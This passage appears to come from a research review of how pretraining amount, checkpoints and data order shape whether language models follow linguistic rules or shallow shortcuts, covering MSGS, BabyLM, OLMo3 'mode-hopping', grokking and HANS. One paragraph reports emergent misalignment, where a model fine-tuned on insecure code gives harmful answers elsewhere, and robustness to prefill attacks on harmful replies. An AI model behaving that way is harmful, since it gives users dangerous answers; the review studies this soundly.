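Two pairs among the twelve models each contain a 100-million-word model and a billion-word model with the same training limits. One pair had a limit of 100,000 steps with 512 stretches of text per step, and the other had a limit of 31,000 steps with 1,024. Comparing the choices within each pair would come much closer to isolating the effect of the amount of text. The published plots group models by amount of text and don't identify individual models, but the models are public, so other researchers could run the comparison.

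The largest uncertainty concerns RoBERTa-base. It is a single model, so there are only three classifiers for each pair of features, compared with nine for each of the smaller amounts of text. Other researchers pretrained it on news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books, so the variety of its text, and not only the amount, may have affected the results. For example, news and web pages contain many headlines in title case, which might change how a model treats capital letters. Nobody has tested this, and it would not explain the results for the other cues.

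The first part of the study's main conclusion is better supported than the second. Evidence that more pretraining text weakens the preference for shortcuts comes from several models of the same design. Only one model, which differs from the others in several ways, came to prefer the rule without any disambiguating examples.

### The gap between 1 and 30 billion words

The preference seems to change somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text, but Warstadt and colleagues tested no amounts in between. The change might be gradual across the whole range, or it might happen quickly at 2 billion or 20 billion words. The amount of text needed might also depend on the pair of features, with models favoring the rule over one cue after much less pretraining text than over another.

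The researchers note that ELMo and BERT, the first pretrained language models with major successes, used amounts of text in this range. They suggest that, with the architectures of the time, pretraining on less text than some threshold may be unlikely to help much in most applications, and that this could explain why language models existed for years before they became useful in this way. This is a lot to infer from a gap in the data. A model can be useful on ordinary tasks while still preferring shortcuts, and later models have been useful with much less text. In the BabyLM results, ELC-BERT, pretrained on 100 million words, averaged 0.78 on a set of standard language-understanding tasks, against 0.79 for RoBERTa-base.

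BERT falls inside the gap, since it was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words. Samuel and colleagues measured an average LBS of −0.10 for BERT, which would fit a model partway between the two preferences. But BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning both differed from RoBERTa's, so this is only weak evidence. Filling the gap properly would take several models of the same design, pretrained on perhaps 3, 10 and 30 billion words from the same sources.

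### Other measurements of the same models

Zhang and colleagues examined the same thirteen models with four other methods, none of which involves a competing surface cue. Their results can be used to test the idea that models need less pretraining text to represent linguistic features than to use them.

They first used probing. They froze each pretrained model and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read linguistic information out of its internal representations. The ten probing tasks included identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations between words, and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On average, the models achieved 90% of their total improvement with fewer than 20 million words of pretraining. For syntax, about 10 million words were enough.

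The MSGS controls fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, so a model could learn a feature during the control itself. Probing avoids this problem because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A probe can still learn part of the task by itself, so Zhang and colleagues also probed three RoBERTa models with random weights and counted only improvements over them. However, the probing tasks don't match the MSGS features exactly. For instance, the part-of-speech task covers adjectives, but no task tests for the form of the main verb.

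The second method used BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Bazin and colleagues list average scores for these models of 59% after 1 million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million, where guessing would give 50%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 100-million-word models were within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and additional text raised the score by only 6 points. The models learned subject-verb agreement especially early, with nearly all of the improvement between 1 and 10 million words. They learned long-distance relations more slowly, such as the one between a question word and the gap it leaves later in the sentence. None of them learned certain subtle facts about quantifiers, such as that "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is acceptable and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is not.

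The third method was ordinary fine-tuning on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes answering yes-or-no questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The timing was quite different here, with performance on most of the tasks rising fastest after 1 billion words and showing no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

Zhang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the delay. SuperGLUE tasks may need everyday knowledge, which takes more text to acquire than grammar does. Scores on one of their probing tasks, which was designed to need common sense, support this because they rose substantially only between 1 and 30 billion words. Alternatively, the models may already represent the linguistic features they need but fail to use them, as on MSGS. SuperGLUE scores cannot separate these explanations, since either problem would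 lead to wrong answers.

The fourth method addressed the reason for the delay more directly. The researchers had suspected that linguistic features are present early but become easy to read out only later, which would explain why models take so long to prefer them. To test this they used minimum description length, a measure of how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the model's representations. They divided the training data into eleven portions, the first containing 0.1% of the examples. They then trained a probe on the first portion and used it to predict the second, trained another on the first two and used it to predict the third, and so on. The total length is

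*L* = *t*₁ − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(correct labels of portion *i* + 1), summed over *i* = 1 to 10,

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* portions gives to the correct labels of the next. Each label in the first portion costs one bit, because there are two possibilities and no probe yet to predict them. If a probe picks up a feature from a few examples, its predictions are good from early on and the total is small.

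Description length fell at about the same rate as probing accuracy rose, and most of the change was complete by 100 million words. The researchers had expected a later improvement but found no sign of it. They warn that description length may not separate the two things they wanted to compare. It depended mostly on how well a probe performed after training on all the data, so it was bound to resemble ordinary probing accuracy.

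The study by Zhang and colleagues gives good support to the claim that models represent grammatical information early. Probing, BLiMP and the MSGS controls all indicate that most of this information is in place by 100 million words, and these methods have different weaknesses. The evidence that models only start to rely on it later still comes from MSGS, because SuperGLUE only shows that they learn something important late. All of these results come from the same small group of models, so any peculiarity in their pretraining would affect every measurement.

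### Models with at most 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge of 2023 tested whether better training methods could produce a linguistic preference from 10 million or 100 million words, amounts at which the RoBERTa models had clearly favoured the shortcut. In an appendix to their findings, Warstadt and colleagues give the LBS of the leading entries on each of the six ambiguous tasks, leaving out the control tasks that raise the leaderboard averages. For comparison, they also tested RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, which were pretrained on much more text. Llama 2, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights and was pretrained on about 2 trillion words.

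| Model | Pretraining words | Control construction / "the" | Control construction / order | "-ing" verb / "the" | "-ing" verb / order | Adjective / "the" | Adjective / order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | about 2 trillion | 0.93 | 0.23 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −0.19 | −0.74 | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion | 0.46 | −0.58 | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.36 | −0.57 | −0.37 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
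| ELC-BERT | 100 million | −0.51 | −0.46 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.53 | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million | 0.35 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.99 | 0.34 | −0.60 | −0.39 |
| OPT-125M | 10 million | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.72 | −0.77 | 0.13 | −0.68 | −0.45 |

("Order" stands for whether "the" comes before "a".)

More pretraining text helped a little when the model's design stayed roughly the same. Going from 10 million to 100 million words raised the average by about 0.1 for ELC-BERT and by 0.06 for OPT-125M. Individual tasks could still go the other way. ELC-BERT had no preference between the control construction and "the" after 10 million words, but leaned towards "the" after 100 million.

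Across models of different designs, the amount of pretraining text predicted average scores poorly. Llama 2 was pretrained on about 20,000 times as much text as either of the two best entries, but its average was lower than both. In 2020 the researchers suggested that more pretraining than RoBERTa-base received might produce a more consistent preference for linguistic rules. Llama 2's scores are some evidence against a simple version of this idea, since it followed the shortcut almost perfectly when the choice was between "-ing" verbs and the order of "the" and "a". However, Llama 2 isn't a fair continuation of the RoBERTa series, because it processes text from left to right and is hundreds of times larger, and the settings for fine-tuning a model of that size could easily affect its choices.

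In the RoBERTa-base row, the competition's results conflict with the original study's. The model's scores against "the" were moderately positive for adjectives and for the control construction, which fits its preference in 2020, but its score for "-ing" verbs was −0.95. The different selection of cues cannot explain this, because the cue here is the same. The competition's other changes in procedure could be responsible, or scores for this pair may vary a great deal from run to run. Either way, a preference that reverses under a moderate change of procedure cannot be a fixed property of the pretrained model.

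### Which training choices helped

The two entries with the highest averages were ELC-BERT, which changed the model's architecture, and Contextualizer, which changed the arrangement of the training data. Each layer in ELC-BERT receives a weighted combination of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer layer mainly builds on the one before it. Contextualizer cut the corpus into chunks and joined chunks from different contexts, repeating this 40 times, so that 100 million words yielded as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion. The organisers conclude that both kinds of change can improve MSGS scores substantially.

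ELC-BERT's average was negative in Charpentier and Samuel's repeated runs, which weakens the case for the architecture. Another entry, Boot-BERT, started from the same underlying design and averaged −0.22.

Long training is another possible explanation. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times and its 10 million words more than 2,000 times. According to the organisers, the winning model processed about as many training samples as BERT, using only about 3% as much text. Contextualizer was also trained extensively on a small corpus. *ToddlerBERTa* (2023), an entry based on very small models, names undertraining as one reason for low MSGS scores. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the following year's challenge, the computation used for pretraining was strongly related to the average score, though not to the MSGS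 score. These findings fit the T5 result and strengthen the suspicion that some of the apparent effect of more text comes from more training. But repetition alone did not produce a preference for the rule, since every published version of Boot-BERT's design was also trained for a very long time and its average was still negative.

Changing the pretraining task can also change how much a classifier relies on particular features, even when the amount of text stays the same. When Samuel and colleagues gave their models access to paraphrases during pretraining, the resulting classifiers relied more on irregular verbs and less on the word "the", but also more on sentence length. The average barely changed because these shifts partly cancelled out.

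### How noisy the scores were

Charpentier and Samuel repeated their fine-tuning runs with different random seeds and learning rates. Scores varied most for LTG-BERT, the model underlying ELC-BERT, when it was pretrained on 10 million words. On one ambiguous task it averaged −0.18 over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.80. A spread this wide means that the typical run had a strong preference, for the rule in some runs and for the shortcut in others, so a single run would be almost useless for judging the model's behavior on that task. On another task the same model averaged −0.96 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so a single run would be quite informative.

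Many differences in the table above are smaller than this. For example, chance variation on one or two tasks could easily produce the 0.06 gap between the two OPT-125M models. Large differences that recur on several tasks are more trustworthy, but even the positive averages of ELC-BERT and Contextualizer need to hold up in repeated runs before they count as evidence of a real preference.

*Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* points out that the competition's official software used identical validation and test sets, so teams that adjusted their fine-tuning settings could get inflated scores. On MSGS, this would be worse than ordinary overfitting because the test consists of disambiguating examples. A team that picked the settings with the best score would be using the rule's labels to choose between classifiers. The result would then show what a model can do under favourable settings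 rather than what it does by default.

The competition also left out inoculation, the addition of a few disambiguating examples to the training data. Many entries scored close to −1 on several tasks, and without inoculation it is impossible to tell which of them were close to switching to the rule. In the 2020 experiment, the runs with inoculation had been more informative about models of this size than the runs without it.

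Later rounds dropped MSGS. Mueller and colleagues list the text-only tasks for 2024 as BLiMP, its supplement, the language-understanding tasks and EWoK, a new test of world knowledge. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), an entry in the 2025 round, lists seven fine-tuning tasks, all for language understanding, such as question answering and paraphrase detection. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official tasks for 2026 add comparisons with human reading times and with the ages at which children learn words, but they still do not include MSGS. Models from these rounds therefore have no official scores for their preference between rules and shortcuts.

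## How the choice changes between checkpoints of one model

In the MSGS study, Warstadt and colleagues compared models that they had pretrained separately, each from its own random starting weights. Two checkpoints from a single run share the same starting weights, architecture and training up to the earlier checkpoint, so any difference between them must come from the training in between. Checkpoints can also be very close together, whereas the amount of pretraining text in the MSGS study rose at least tenfold at each step. They can therefore show the order in which a model acquires its abilities, and whether a preference for the rule builds up gradually, appears suddenly or comes and goes.

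This design has its own weaknesses. All the checkpoints come from one run, and a second run might develop differently. The amounts of text and computation grow together, so their effects cannot be separated. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on the same amount of text. *Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pretraining and fine-tuning interact, points out that only a small share of large language models have public checkpoints.

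### Six tests on OLMo3 and Apertus

Wen and colleagues tested two model families whose developers have published all the data and checkpoints: OLMo3, from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, with 8 and 70 billion. The developers pretrained these models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is 9 to 90 times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, a standard estimate of how much text makes the best use of a given computing budget. Undertraining is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results that follow. The researchers left out the later training stages and used only checkpoints from a period when the text was in random order.

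They gave each checkpoint six kinds of prompt in which a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Test question | Shallow answer | Correct answer | Do the examples fit both patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise is "Negative" | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative | no |
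| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + *a* | 83 | 16 | yes |
| Successive answer | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 60 | the next number in the run | 8 | yes |
| Truthy answer | Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury. | False | True | yes |
| Intuitive answer | none | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 | no examples |
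| Multi-hop persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | none defined | the doctor's name | no |

In every test except the last, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers instead of grading text it wrote, so a checkpoint could not lose marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

On all six tests, some models switched repeatedly between the two kinds of answer during pretraining. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping". In the persona test, for example, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler from generic facts, such as the name of his dog, about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on follow-up questions about his life, however, ranged from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. (There are only five questions per person, so one or two of them can move this figure a long way.)

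### The "answer + 1" prompt

The clearest example comes from a version of the successive-answer test. The prompt begins with 32 sums whose answers run from 1 to 32, starting with 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. Arithmetic fits all of them, and so does adding one to the previous answer. The prompt then ends with a new sum, such as 68 − 62, for which arithmetic gives 6 and the counting pattern gives 33. In the terms used for classifiers, the 32 sums are ambiguous training data and the final one is a disambiguating example.

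After 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo3-32B got 81% of these test questions right. After 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and after 2.21 trillion it got 81.7%. Each interval of 20 billion tokens is less than 1% of the text the model had already processed.

The score of 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens shows that the model consistently favoured the counting pattern, much as a classifier with a linguistic bias score of −1 consistently follows the shortcut. A model that had only lost its ability to subtract would, at least some of the time, give the correct answer a higher probability than it gives 33.

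### Noise, choice of metric and optimisation

Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for these swings. One was general noise in the model's performance, which would affect other tests too, so they ran the same checkpoints on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge. Scores on these were stable throughout pretraining, so the model was not temporarily bad at everything. The six tests could still be unusually sensitive, because two answers are closely matched in them and a small change in the weights could reverse their order. Common datasets mostly lack a strong alternative to the right answer.

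The choice of metric could also exaggerate the swings. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can jump even if the model's probabilities change smoothly. The researchers therefore also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained. This is good evidence that the swings are real, but it doesn't show how large the change inside the model is. Suppose the two answers share all the probability, and the correct answer's share falls from 75% to 25% on every question. The difference in probability then falls from 0.5 to −0.5, while accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A moderate shift across all the questions could therefore look like a complete collapse.

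The swings between checkpoints might also come from noise in optimisation, because training adjusts the weights in small steps that can overshoot and bounce back. To test this, the researchers loaded checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, trained them for one more step on random pretraining text, and measured the answer probabilities again. The probabilities barely changed, even with small batches and a very large learning rate. A single step therefore cannot explain the swings, but neighbouring checkpoints are many steps apart, and the experiment does not test how small changes accumulate.

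As a more demanding check, Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B and repeated the successive-answer test. If the weights only fluctuate around one stable solution, their average should lie near that solution and behave consistently. The swings became smaller but did not disappear. Some of the instability may therefore come from such fluctuation, while the rest seems to involve changes that last longer than five checkpoints or that averaging cannot cancel.

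### Larger models and different datasets

Larger models gave the correct answer more often. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on a letter-counting version of the repetitive-answer test throughout pretraining, and it nearly always preferred the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball problem. OLMo3-32B did better on both but was unstable. Increasing model size therefore mostly moves the swings to harder problems rather than removing them, and a small model may look stable only because it never stops following the shallow pattern. Larger models lose their advantage when compared with smaller ones at checkpoints that took the same amount of computation, because they use more computation for each token.

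A checkpoint that follows the examples on one dataset may fall back on its usual labels on another. SST-2 and IMDB are both collections of film reviews labelled for sentiment, but when the researchers flipped the labels on both, the correlation between the two sets of scores across checkpoints was only 0.43. Between sentiment and topic datasets, it was close to zero. These results don't fit well with the name "mode-hopping", which suggests that a checkpoint is in one state or the other.

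Wen and colleagues suggest that the shallow cues differ even where the concept is the same. IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which could make a model favour the usual labels more strongly. They had another language model paraphrase each dataset twice, which left the cues mostly unchanged, and found strong correlations between the versions, which supports their suggestion. Correlations between datasets were also higher in larger models. Even so, a score from one dataset does not reliably indicate a checkpoint's general preference.

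### Selected pretraining text and the idea of competing circuits

The researchers also tried to control the swings by choosing the pretraining text. They continued pretraining an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on three different selections of text. One was random, one consisted of text that had been followed by more counting on the "answer + 1" test in the original run, and one consisted of text that had been followed by more arithmetic. The model swung back and forth on the random text, but its behaviour settled in the intended direction on each of the other two.

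This is the best evidence that the text itself matters, because the researchers changed it and saw the predicted effect. But the experiment was small and used only one checkpoint. The researchers also selected the text using the same test that measured the result, so the experiment doesn't show that the selected text would produce a preference for rules in general.

They interpret these results as competition for limited capacity. On their account, a model learns circuits (groups of connected parts of the network that each do a particular job) for shallow patterns early on. More general circuits develop later and have to share the same weights. The text in each stretch of pretraining then determines which circuits prevail. This would explain why larger models do better, and it fits the experiment with selected text.

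The explanation based on competing circuits remains a conjecture. The experiments don't identify the circuits or measure how much capacity they take up. Because the pretraining text was in random order, two samples of 20 billion tokens should have almost the same composition, and it isn't obvious why one would favour counting and the next arithmetic. The two circuits might be so evenly matched that tiny differences determine which one prevails, but then a full explanation would have to include why they stay so evenly matched over trillions of tokens.

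An appendix to the study casts doubt on a related idea, that checkpoints generalise well when their internal solution is simple. The researchers compared several measures of complexity with performance across checkpoints. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but the researchers had picked the best network layer for each measure, and a random baseline reached 0.4 when they did the same for it. Checkpoints that did well could have either high or low complexity.

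### What the swings imply for fine-tuned classifiers

Most of these results come from prompts. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples could amplify a checkpoint's initial preference or override it.

The tests also differ from MSGS in what competes with the rule. In the flipped-answer test, the examples contradict the usual meaning of the labels, so they are not ambiguous. The test measures whether a model gives up prior knowledge when the evidence is against it. The successive-answer test uses ambiguous examples, but its shortcut depends on their order in the prompt, and fine-tuning normally shuffles examples, which would remove the pattern. The truthy-answer test is the most similar to an ambiguous classification task, since truth and plausibility both predict every label in the prompt, but plausibility is very different from a surface cue like the word "the".

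Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints in two further tests. In one, they trained checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, or on distances from an unnamed city to other cities, and tested whether they could identify the function or city. The other tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Results varied between checkpoints in both tests. Training on the same insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

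Neither test is a classification task with competing cues. The second result is still relevant because the insecure code is ambiguous in a looser sense, fitting both a narrow lesson about code and a broad lesson about behaviour. The same fine-tuning data can teach different things depending on when in pretraining the fine-tuning begins.

The differences can also persist after longer fine-tuning. The researchers picked two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their prompts and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks in which a user writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to complete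 (53% against 21%). The researchers chose these checkpoints as extreme cases, so a typical pair would probably differ less.

### Swings within a long-term trend

The MSGS study found that models pretrained on more text were easier to turn towards the rule. This can be consistent with swings of 80 percentage points within 20 billion tokens, since a preference can become more common over trillions of tokens while still changing sharply over shorter stretches. Wen and colleagues also report that models follow the real task more often as pretraining continues. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) likewise reports that the amount of pretraining clearly affected how well a prompted model did on HANS, the challenge set for natural language inference.

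The MSGS averages would also hide most swings of this kind. If a model's preferences on twenty tasks varied independently, their average would vary less than a quarter as much as the preference on a single task. Averaging over several models would reduce the variation further. The low correlations between datasets in OLMo3 suggest that preferences could be fairly independent, although nobody has measured this for MSGS.

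RoBERTa-base was the only model in the original study that often followed the rule without any disambiguating examples, but its results come from a single checkpoint at the end of one pretraining run. If its preference fluctuated during pretraining as OLMo3's did, stopping slightly earlier or later might have given a different answer for some pairs of features. The known fluctuations occurred in much larger models after far more text, so they are a reason for caution but not evidence that the RoBERTa-base result was an accident.

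### Rules that appear late in training

Other studies follow a model while it learns the ambiguous task itself. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reused two tasks from McCoy and colleagues, turning statements into questions and changing verbs from past to present. Transformers in earlier experiments had followed word order instead of sentence structure. Murty and colleagues suspected that these experiments had ended too soon, because training stopped when accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off.

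"Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers" reports results from transformers trained from random weights for 300,000 steps, with ten runs for each network depth. At the usual stopping point, average accuracy on the withheld sentence types was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs, even at the best depth. With further training it rose to around 80%, and several runs became almost perfect. The paper calls this "structural grokking", after an earlier finding that networks can start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

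Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this change because it had been at its ceiling throughout. A researcher who tests a network only once, when it seems to have finished learning, may therefore conclude that it has settled on the shortcut when it would learn the rule with more training. The outcome also varied with depth, as networks with a moderate number of layers often learned the hierarchical rule, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did within the 300,000 steps.

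Fine-tuning a pretrained model can produce a similar delay. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on challenge sets kept rising until about the tenth. With few training examples, fine-tuning can instead move a model toward the shortcut. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports that accuracy on the HANS examples where the shortcut fails dropped as soon as fine-tuning began and did not recover with more steps.

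### Sudden acquisition of grammar during pretraining

A model may suddenly become able to represent grammatical features. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT from three random seeds and examined the checkpoints. They focused on attention heads, which determine which other words the network uses to process a given word. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object.

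This specialisation appeared quickly, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, as word prediction improved steeply. Scores on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Accuracy on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose sharply soon afterwards. This order suggests that the model develops an internal structure for grammar before it can use it.

To test whether the specialised heads were really necessary, the researchers changed the quantity that training minimises to

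*L*(*x*) = *L*₀(*x*) + λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *L*₀ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words of a pair. A positive λ suppresses this attention by penalizing it, and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the normal models averaged 74% on BLiMP, while models with suppressed attention averaged 67%. Encouraging the attention left the BLiMP score at 74% but lowered the average on language-understanding tasks from 0.74 to 0.59.

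That last figure is a reason not to assume that more grammatical structure always helps. Chen and colleagues also found signs of a competing strategy. When they suppressed the grammatical attention, the models improved suddenly at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual jump. If the suppression lasted past this point, the grammatical heads no longer emerged normally, even after the suppression ended. Suppressing them for only the first 3,000 steps did no harm and slightly improved word prediction for a while.

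These experiments include an intervention inside the model that favours one strategy over another, which the capacity account lacks. But they do not include ambiguous training data, so they do not show whether a classifier would use the grammatical information rather than a simpler cue.

### Runs that never settle

*Sometimes I am a Tree* connects instability to the mixture of training data. The study trained small transformers from random weights on ambiguous questions, with 50 random seeds for each mixture, and measured their accuracy on the withheld questions every 2,000 steps. It summarises how unstable a run is by its total variation,

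TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|,

the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that stays at 0% or at 100% has a total variation of zero. The three OLMo3-32B scores on the "answer + 1" test, by comparison, change by about 81 percentage points each time.

Besides the questions, the training data contained statements that the network only had to copy. Some had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and in the others any extra clause came at the end. The statements left the question task ambiguous, but they largely determined whether the network learned the hierarchical rule. None of the 50 runs learned it when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, and most runs learned it when every copied statement had one.

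With a mixture of the two kinds, more runs switched back and forth between the rules. The runs that stabilized ended at either 0% or 100%, so each followed only one rule, and with some mixtures, which rule it was depended on the seed.

The number of different grammatical structures among the copied statements with a middle clause also mattered. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks had only memorised how to handle those structures. With 5 to 20, the runs were unstable, and with 50 or more, they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

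The resemblance to OLMo3 is suggestive because in both cases ordinary scores stay steady while the underlying preference swings, and the choice of data can stop the swings. General pretraining text also mixes material that rewards different strategies. But these networks have a vocabulary of 72 words and learn one narrow task, and according to the study, its findings may not carry over to larger models.

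### The order of pretraining data

If the mixture of training data affects the choice, the order might too. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on four preceding examples. One group received equal numbers of both tasks throughout. The other group's data was initially 90% copy-last, and that share fell steadily to 50%.

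All 100 networks in the second group learned to do both tasks on new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 in the first. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the two tasks. Networks that had learned the tasks in equal proportions often began to refuse the other task as well, while networks with the uneven start mostly refused only the intended one.

The reason seems to be how the networks had arranged the tasks internally. After an even start, both tasks depended on the same attention block in the second layer, and disabling it reduced accuracy on both to about half. After an uneven start, disabling that block ruined copying of the first symbol but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%, so fine-tuning could change one task without disturbing the other.

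The schedule in this experiment changes the total as well as the order, because a share that falls steadily from 90% to 50% also gives the networks more copy-last material overall. A second experiment controls for this better. Networks learned short invented biographies that obeyed or broke rules, such as that anyone called Bob is a builder. In one group, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining, and in the other it stayed at 40%, which gives about the same total. Both groups were then fine-tuned on rule-following sentences only. Afterwards, the biographies they wrote freely obeyed the rules about equally well, but when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the group that had first seen mostly rule-following sentences was less likely to break it.

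The order of pretraining data can change the effect of later fine-tuning, at least in small artificial networks. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far this extends to larger models. Their tasks also differ from those in which a model must choose between a rule and a shortcut, because the examples in each prompt show which symbol to copy.

### Fine-tuning successive checkpoints on ambiguous data

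The most direct test would combine the two designs by fine-tuning several checkpoints from one pretraining run on the same ambiguous task. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, came close to this test. They pretrained models similar to T5 on 5 million words of speech addressed to children, saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, and found that the one at 130,000 steps did best on ambiguous question and passive tasks after fine-tuning. They give results only for that checkpoint, so how performance changed across checkpoints is unknown.

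In their main results, the source of the pretraining text made at least as much difference as a tenfold increase in its amount. After fine-tuning on ambiguous questions, the best model pretrained on child-directed speech moved the main auxiliary in 73% of the withheld questions, compared with 46% for the same design pretrained on 10 million words of Wikipedia. Models pretrained on other sources passed 50% only with about 100 million words of web text or simplified Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. More text helped within each source, as in the MSGS study. The comparison with Wikipedia may slightly favor child-directed speech, because the researchers chose the number of training steps that worked best for child-directed speech and used the same number for Wikipedia.

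Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia did not help (20% with it, 27% without). Mueller and Linzen suggest presenting the simpler language first, in a curriculum like those of Bruijns and colleagues, but they did not try it.

No published study appears to fine-tune neighbouring checkpoints on ambiguous classification tasks such as those in MSGS and report the result for each. OLMo3's public checkpoints would make such a study possible. It would need several fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, since runs from the same pretrained model can generalise very differently, as *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found. It would also need the control tasks at every checkpoint.

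## Classifiers trained on ordinary datasets

In a dataset compiled for a practical task, a shortcut usually fits most of the labels but not all, and the exceptions are unplanned disambiguating examples. Researchers don't have a list of the cues in such a dataset, so they have to suspect a shortcut and then build a challenge set, a test set in which that shortcut gives wrong answers. The best-known case is natural language inference.

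### Natural language inference and HANS

Each example in natural language inference has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). The training set MNLI has 392,702 such examples. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the workers may have saved effort by reusing the premise's words whenever they needed an entailed sentence.

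*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS challenge set to test for three shortcuts based on this overlap. For each one, the table gives an example, with the premise before the arrow, and the paper's counts of MNLI training examples that fit or contradict the shortcut.

| Shortcut | It assumes that a premise entails | Right answer | Wrong answer | Fit | Contradict |
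|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
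| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the counts in the first row include those in the other two. When a hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the label is "entailment" 89% of the time. The other 261 examples contradict the shortcut, but in about half of them (133), the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could learn to treat a missing negation as a sign of contradiction and otherwise keep using the shortcut.

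Ordinary test scores barely reflect this choice. The 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.07% of the training set, a smaller share than the lowest level of inoculation in MSGS. If counterexamples are equally rare in MNLI's development set, which researchers use for testing, it contains about seven among its 9,815 examples. A classifier that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

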